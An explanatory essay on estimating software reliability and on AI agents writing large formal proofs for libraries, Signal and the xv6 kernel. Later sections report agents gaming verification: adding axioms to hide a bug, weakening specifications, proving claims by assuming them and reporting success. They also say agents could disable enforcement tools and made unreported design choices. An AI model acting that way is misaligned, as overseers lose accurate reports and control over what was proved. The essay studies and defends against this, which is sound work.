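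Assessors need to search for the worst case because an assumption that looks cautious may not be. For example, an assessor might assume that a faulty program's chance of failing on each use is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, which seems pessimistic because the average is one half. Under this assumption, however, most faulty programs would fail almost at once, so even a short record without failures makes a fault seem very unlikely. After 1,000 uses without failure, the calculated chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is about 1 in 18,000, but in the true worst case it is 1 in 38.

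After a single dangerous failure, the probability that the program is faultless drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage of the method because it matches what engineers do, which is to withdraw the program and find and repair the fault. The repaired program is a new product that needs a new estimate. Ordinary updates raise the same difficulty, since the hours of failure-free operation belong to the earlier version.

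### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Designers can also require less of any one program. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was faultless, and the target was at most one failure in 1,000 occasions when the reactor must shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

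Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities can underestimate how often both fail, because some demands may be difficult for both. Suppose that 1 per cent of demands are difficult, and that each system fails independently on a tenth of these and never on the rest. Each system then fails once in 1,000 demands on average. Multiplying gives one joint failure in a million demands, but the actual rate is one in 10,000.

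Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different probability for the simple system, B, namely the probability that it has any fault. If B is faultless, the reactor always shuts down when it should. If B has a fault, they assume the worst, that B fails whenever the complex system, A, does. The two systems together can therefore fail only when A fails and B is faulty.

These two conditions are independent once their probabilities are known. A may succeed on one demand and fail on the next, but B is either faulty or faultless for all of them. Learning that a particular demand defeated A therefore says nothing about whether B has a fault. This gives

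P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B faulty).

If A fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, and the chance that B is faulty is 1 in 1,000, the chance that both fail on the same demand is at most 1 in 10 million. Testers can establish the figure for A at 99 per cent confidence with about 46,000 failure-free test demands. A proof and a careful review can support the figure for B.

Assessors have only estimates of these probabilities, though, and a single mistake can affect both. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes that defeat both systems:

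P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B faulty).

British guidance on nuclear systems recommends claiming a probability of failure from common causes no lower than 1 in 100,000. With that value of C, the total in the example is about 1.01 in 100,000. Common causes account for 99 per cent of this, so better evidence that B is faultless would barely change the total.

Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one that the system had judged healthier could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. A mistaken requirement about when to count a computer as healthy had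 made the backup useless.

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later found a way to handle linked estimates without C, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that A fails in fewer than 1 of 10,000 demands, and 90 per cent confident that the chance of a fault in B is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor can then be 85 per cent confident that the chance of both failing is below 1 in 100 million. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but they also have to deal with dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the two channels.

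A second channel can also do harm by acting when it should not. In a power station, this causes an unnecessary and expensive shutdown. In an aircraft, a monitor that switches off a working system may create a new danger.

### Where does the 0.9 come from?

The weakest premise of these results is someone's estimate of the probability that a program is faultless. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in making such estimates. According to Strigini and Povyakalo, people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software sees few products and may never learn whether one of them contained a fault.

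An assessor could base confidence on the development method's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor began with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight faultless products in a row would justify a probability of 0.9, 98 would justify 0.99, and 998 would justify 0.999. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity. Nor can anyone know that the earlier products were faultless, only that no fault has appeared. To get around this last problem, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest assuming that those products have a very low failure rate instead of none.

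Engineers can also estimate how many faults the program had before verification and what share of them verification removes. Suppose they expect an average of two dangerous faults, and their methods catch 95 per cent of them. An average of 0.1 then remains, and if faults occur independently, the chance that none is left is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. If the methods catch only 80 per cent, the chance drops to 67 per cent. A proof may catch nearly all the coding errors, but it does not catch errors in the requirement it starts from.

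In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem. Their view now looks too pessimistic about whether code matches its specification, since CompCert and seL4 have excellent records in that respect. It still seems about right for a whole product. A false assumption about the cache made seL4 crash in 2026, which counts as a fault in these calculations. Too few verified products have long, well-documented service to support the figure of 0.9 by counting, so for now it is an informed guess.

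### When the arithmetic hides a problem

An assessor could try to build the estimate from the separate claims in an assurance case. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such methods and found that nine gave implausible answers in some cases. Two of the other three had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce.

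Denney, Pai and Habli calculate confidence in a computation as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof. With equal weights, a perfect proof of a specification known to be wrong would give 50 per cent confidence, when the sensible answer is close to zero. Averages can also conceal missing evidence. If a safety case covers 21 hazards and the team has dealt with only 20, a plain average is 95 per cent. Dividing those 20 hazards into 40 smaller ones raises the average to 98 per cent without making the aircraft any safer.

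Graydon and Holloway found little evidence in favour of the methods. The inventors of one had compared its results with the judgements of 31 master's students. Researchers had surveyed 21 safety experts about another, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system should enter service.

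Rushby (2017) gives a reason to keep trying to measure confidence: DO-178C sets far fewer objectives at level D than at level A, and without a measure nobody can say how much assurance is lost at level D. The method he and Bloomfield published in 2026 can add up doubts instead of averaging confidence. If each of the eight claims in the elevator case has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is no more than 8 per cent, even if the doubts are related. If the specification is certainly wrong, the total doubt is 100 per cent, however good the proof is.

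Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect their method. That removes a known defect, but it does not show that 92 per cent of systems with a calculated confidence of 92 per cent turn out to be safe. Adding the doubts about each claim can also be too cautious in a large case. If there are 100 claims with a 1 per cent doubt about each, adding the doubts leaves no confidence, whereas treating them as independent leaves 37 per cent. The method therefore has different formulas for different degrees of dependence.

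Researchers were still debating in 2025 whether to use ordinary probabilities to express confidence. An engineer who has studied twenty similar products and one who has made a quick guess may both write 0.9, so the number does not show how much evidence supports it. Some methods therefore record belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, but Graydon and Holloway had already found that five of the six such methods they examined gave implausible results. Most practitioners interviewed by researchers preferred qualitative methods, and some worried about the extra work, the lack of guidance and whether the numbers could be trusted.

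In slides for NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield describes the sum of doubts as a way to explore trade-offs rather than reach a verdict. Even rough estimates can help with this. If the elevator team puts its doubt about the specification at 5 per cent and its doubt about the proof at 0.1 per cent, it should spend the next month with structural engineers and test pilots before looking for a second proof checker.

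## What changes when AI writes the program and the proof?

Hardly any software has had a proof to use in such calculations, because proofs took too much labor. The proof of seL4's 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. In 2026, language models began to write proofs of that size, and much larger ones, within weeks or months. They work as agents, which run programs, read the results and try again without a person at each step. This works well for proofs because the proof checker rejects every faulty attempt and reports where it failed.

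People still have to decide what to prove, although agents now often draft that part too.

### 123 libraries that don't crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, produced with the formal-methods company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz harnesses. A fuzzer is a program that feeds random data to another program to make it crash, and a harness is the short piece of code that passes the data to a library's functions. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned each harness into a theorem:

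1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for a RISC-V processor. It adds checks that stop the program if it uses invalid memory or does something undefined.
2. A tool takes the bytes of this program, a formal semantics of RISC-V and a model of how Linux runs a program. From these it generates the statement that the program never crashes, and nobody writes any part of that statement by hand.
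3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it corrects the library, and the tool generates a new statement for the corrected program.

The fourth step gives the AI an incentive to cheat, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalised changes to the library, rewarded proofs showing which inputs a change affects, and logged every change for audit.

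The theorem guarantees that the program finishes normally for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no invalid memory access and no failed check. Some harnesses also test whether decompressing compressed data returns the original, and the theorem covers that too. Claude proved such theorems for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some of these bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach.

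Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion. Lim and colleagues report that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and 239 proofs of that size would total about 143 million. A billion would mean more than four million lines per proof, so 180 million must be about right.

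The proofs do not cover multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at run time, or hardware faults, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Most people also run the verified libraries on Intel, AMD or Arm processors and without the added checks. The proofs are good evidence about the source code, but another compiler could still mistranslate it.

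A larger gap comes from using the harness as the specification. Lim and colleagues show this with a small library that lets a program open a block of data, read it in pieces and close it. Suppose the block has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. After the first read, 24 bytes are left, so the library should cut the second request to 24. Instead, it compares the request with the full length of 64, allows all 40, and reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, where the faulty comparison gives the right answer. A proof about the harness therefore succeeds for every input, although any ordinary program that reads in pieces can trigger the bug.

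Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that treat the input as a list of calls to make, in any order and number. Such a harness must prevent calls that break the library's rules. Otherwise it would soon read from a block it had already closed, causing a crash that would be the caller's fault. With the right rules, a proof about the harness covers every program that uses the library properly. Agents drafted harnesses of this kind for 29 libraries from the code and documentation, and the researchers checked them by hand. Proving them is harder, because the prover must handle call sequences of any length. The researchers have published the harnesses as challenges for others.

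The rules can also be wrong. If a harness blocks an order of calls that the library permits, it hides any fault that occurs only in that order, as one of Accord's contracts did for a signature scheme.

### Signal's messaging code

Google DeepMind chose a more ambitious property for its test case, the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the company's AlphaProof Code agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections in Lean, down to machine instructions. Earlier protocol proofs, including those for Wi-Fi before the KRACK attack, mostly concerned the design. A proof about compiled code also rules out programming errors that would undermine a sound design.

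Kohli and Chaudhuri give the length as over three million lines. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million, perhaps because the two counts include different files. According to EconoTimes, the proof covers a test program for sessions and messages between two people, not all of libsignal, the library the app uses.

According to DeepMind's account of the work in *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), experts decided what to prove, the agents proved it in four weeks, and people had to check only about 1 per cent of the code.

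DeepMind also reintroduced two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This tested the specification as well as the agents. If the specification had been too weak to exclude a bug, the altered code would still have satisfied it, and no proof of insecurity could have existed. However, two known bugs are a small sample, and the result provides little evidence about kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

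### xv6, from the machine code up

The fullest account of such a project is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), by two researchers at MIT. Zeldovich also took part in Anthropic's project. The paper describes a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching operating systems. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 instructions.

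The xv6 proof covers much of what seL4's proof assumes, including the boot code, the assembly code, the processor's cache of address translations, and devices that write to memory on their own. It also accounts for several processor cores running at once and for a power failure at any moment.

The final theorem is short. If someone types "echo hello world" at the console, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Similar statements cover other commands and combinations of them. If a user stores the word "again" in a file and restarts the computer, searching that file must still find the word. If a user types a command that overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the console, but the user still can't corrupt the kernel.

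The theorem only restricts what the system may print, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore ran xv6 to confirm that it replies. They did not prove that programs keep making progress, or that one program cannot learn another's data. The theorem also assumes certain rules about when one core's writes become visible to another, so it doesn't cover processors with looser rules.

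Because the proof starts from the binary, nobody has to trust GCC, but the agents had to prove GCC's optimizations correct. For example, the kernel keeps a table of 360-byte records and finds a record's number by dividing its distance from the start of the table by 360. Because division is slow, GCC instead shifts the distance by three bits, which divides it by 8, and then multiplies by a constant that has the effect of dividing by 45.

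The same trick works with 8-bit numbers, where the constant is 165 because 45 × 165 = 7,425, which is 1 more than a multiple of 256. To divide 135 by 45, the processor calculates 135 × 165 = 22,275 and keeps the lowest eight bits, which equal 3. The same steps would give 168 for 136, which is not a multiple of 45. The proof therefore had to show that the distance is always an exact multiple of 360.

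The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. In one, a request to stop process number 0 marked an unused entry in the process table, so the next process to use that entry died as soon as it started. Two more bugs were in the trusted material. One was in the official RISC-V model, which let one core restore a page of memory that another core had just removed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it because part of the proof failed.

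That model allowed behaviour that the designers had meant to forbid, which makes a proof harder. Leaving out bad behaviour makes a proof easier, and nobody notices the omission until the real machine misbehaves. CompCert's PowerPC description had such an error. To look for more omissions, the researchers ran short programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. They then proved that the model allows each result they observed.

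The effort took 102 days, including work on the general framework. If both researchers worked on it full time, that is a little over half a person-year. They still designed the layers and central ideas of the proof, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

### How much people still read

The new proofs are much longer than seL4's in relation to the programs:

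| Proof | Program | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per unit of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly (8,725 instructions) | 1.6 million | 240 per line, 183 per instruction |
| Typical library harness | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction |

The figure for xv6 is high partly because the proof covers more, including several user programs that the line count leaves out. The proof is also longer because the agents wrote out steps that a person would find tedious. People writing proofs usually rely on general commands that search for the next steps, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had their agents spell out many of those steps so that Rocq could check the proof faster. The length of an AI-written proof is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty or quality.

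The specification, which people still have to read, is much shorter than the proof. For seL4, the abstract specification has 4,900 lines, or one for every 41 lines of proof. For Signal, the share was about one in a hundred. Neither figure includes everything users have to trust, because they also rely on a model of the processor, which is large and usually written by somebody else.

If Schock's 1 per cent refers to the Lean code, it is still tens of thousands of lines, about as many as in the Darlington shutdown software. Inspecting that software took about 35 person-years. At the same pace, reviewing the 1 per cent within four weeks would have needed about 450 people. Definitions may be quicker to read than Fortran, but it is hard to believe that anyone examined the Lean definitions as closely.

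xv6 shows how to keep the important part short. Every function in the kernel has its own specification, and agents drafted most of them. Users don't have to trust these, because they drop out of the final theorem, just as CompCert's intermediate languages do. If two of them don't fit together, Rocq rejects the final proof. What remains is a statement about what appears on a screen, which someone can judge without knowing how a kernel works, together with the model of the machine.

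Proofs that take little effort to produce also weaken one of the 1979 arguments, that a proof of one version of a program is useless for the next. Changing one line of xv6 can shift addresses throughout the binary and break proofs everywhere. Each time this happened, an agent repaired all the broken proofs within several hours.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to file away the notes of finished work. The agent replied that one part, the theorem that files survive a crash, was not finished. The researchers had believed it was complete. The theorem assumed that after every restart the disk contained a fresh copy of the original files, instead of whatever was on it when the power failed. Under that assumption a crash can't damage anything, so the proof was valid but didn't show that files survive a real crash. An agent had recorded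 the problem earlier, in one item of a long design document that neither researcher had read to the end.

In another case, an agent could not prove that a function for creating files was correct because the function contained a bug the agent had not noticed. The agent changed the kernel and added an axiom that removed the difficulty. Listing the axioms a theorem depends on exposes this trick, and the project's automatic checks listed them continuously. Early on, agents also weakened the specifications of functions to make the proofs easier, which a list of axioms would not reveal. This became less of a problem once the researchers put each specification in a separate file from its proof and made clear which files an agent should change.

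An agent that has to make a check succeed will look for any way to do it, even without intending to deceive. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites an industrial report about an agent that made failing proofs pass by assuming what they were supposed to show, and then reported success. Other researchers saw a model learn to write "assume false", which allows any statement to be proved.

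Errors can also enter when a specification has to describe something that exists only as a program. As part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and a proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. OpenNET reports that the two interpreters agreed on 99.95 per cent of more than 1.7 million random programs, which means they differed on about 850 despite the proof. All the differences were known special cases, but only testing against CPython itself could show that there were no others among the programs tested.

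### Locked specifications and planted errors

Philipp, of the German security company secunet, built a system to check solvers' answers, and designed it on the assumption that agents will cheat. Agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications.

After that review, Philipp's system locks each specification so that the agents that write the program can no longer edit it. An agent that finds a specification impossible to meet may report the problem, with evidence, but may not fix it. Every component comes with a list of what remains unproved, such as axioms and the code that reads files, and a tool compares this list with the code. An agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count, so a different agent rebuilds everything from scratch and repeats the tests.

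Locking a specification prevents later changes but doesn't fix errors already in it. Reviewing agents look for such errors by trying to construct false certificates that the checker should reject, and these become permanent tests. Philipp also uses mutation testing, which deliberately alters a program to see whether verification then fails, as Fonseca and colleagues' tool does.

One such change swapped the commands that end the program after it accepts or rejects a certificate. The altered checker printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected and still passed verification, because the proof covered the decision but not the message. In the corrected version, the program can print "verified" only where the verifier has established that the claim is true.

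Philipp then planted errors to attack the whole system. The proved checkers stopped every attack, and the weak points were again in the unproved code around them. The tools that enforce the rules, such as the lock on specifications, let attacks through in six places, which Philipp repaired and retested. These tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

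The system also found errors in existing tools. Three proof checkers had accepted invalid proofs, and five solvers had each reported that a problem had no solution when it had one. One of the five was Z3, which seL4's developers used to compare the kernel's binary with its C code, but the error in Z3 is not evidence of an error in seL4.

Agents can also review each other's designs. While adapting the xv6 proof to a more realistic model of memory, one agent spent about two days without making progress. Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave its notes to a second agent and then to a third, and each found problems that the others had missed. After about ten rounds of review over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in two hours. But such reviewers are less independent than they look, because agents built on the same model may share its blind spots and fail together, like the programs in Knight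 and Leveson's experiment. It is safer to have a person, or at least a different model, review the few statements that everything else depends on.

### Disagreement over the word "verified"

In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream. He says he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He would then prefer the AI's code to a human programmer's. He argues that the model does no harm if it produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again.

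His prediction about cost has held up well. His argument about nonsense works for proofs but not for specifications, since the checker accepted the worthless crash theorem for xv6. He also considered it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, yet seven months later an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture passed two checkers.

Keles agrees that AI has made verification mainstream but thinks people read too much into the word "verified". Anyone can confirm a reported bug by running the program, but a claim that no bug exists depends on definitions and models that are hard to check. When experts called CompCert or seL4 verified, others could assume that the theorem was worth proving, because the work was hard and the experts' reputations depended on it. Other researchers then reviewed these systems and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has led to a thousand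 times as much "formally verified" software, far more than experts can examine in this way. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

The rule is sensible, and the cases of 2026 support it. "Crash-free for inputs under 64 megabytes when a program reads once" is clumsy but would not mislead a programmer who wants to read twice. Keles is less convincing when he treats all specifications as nearly impossible for outsiders to check. Almost anyone can understand the xv6 theorem about the console, though checking the machine model it relies on still requires experts.

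The verification company Runtime Verification takes a similar view, which also suits its business, in *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026). The piece discusses a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cherny used a couple of short prompts to have an AI model formalise part of Anthropic's software in Lean, which led to 16 corrections. Tolmach and Klaus regard this as an excellent way to find bugs, since formalising software forces people and machines to spell out their assumptions. But it doesn't establish that the software is correct, because the same AI model also chose what to prove.

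De Moura has focused on the checkers. His team's tool Comparator protects a theorem statement from tampering, but someone still has to write a good statement.

### Does it matter to an aviation authority who wrote the proof?

None of these projects was for an aircraft, so they don't show whether an aviation authority would accept such proofs. An applicant would have to base its case on DO-333 and DO-330, which date from 2011, long before language models could write proofs about kernels.

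In principle, who wrote a proof shouldn't affect whether people accept that the code meets its formal specification, which is one step of the applicant's argument. None of DO-333's conditions for a formal method concerns who found the proof. Under DO-330, a language model that writes proofs, like a large solver, needs no qualification if a qualified checker examines its output.

How reliable a proof checker must be depends on who or what writes the proofs. Developers usually qualify a tool by testing it on ordinary examples, which is reasonable if its mistakes would only come up by accident. But an AI agent that makes thousands of attempts, and succeeds whenever the checker accepts a proof, may stumble on a flaw that no honest author would have encountered. For such proofs, an authority could reasonably ask for a checker that is itself proved correct, or for two checkers written by different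 teams.

Someone still has to review whether a formal requirement matches the English one, and here it matters more who wrote it, because the rules on independent review rely on two people making different mistakes. If one copy of a language model drafts the formal requirement and another reviews it, both may misunderstand the English in the same way. The applicant would need to have a qualified person do this review and limit the formal text to what that person can read carefully.

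When AI also writes the program, it may add derived requirements, such as the tenth-of-a-second delay for the gear sensor, that nobody notices and the developer therefore can't report to the safety engineers. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their agents constantly made such choices without mentioning them, and that nobody could review them all. A proof would not expose the delay if the agent had also written it into the specification. The developer would have to compare the specification with the original requirements line by line and ask about every number that appears only in the specification.
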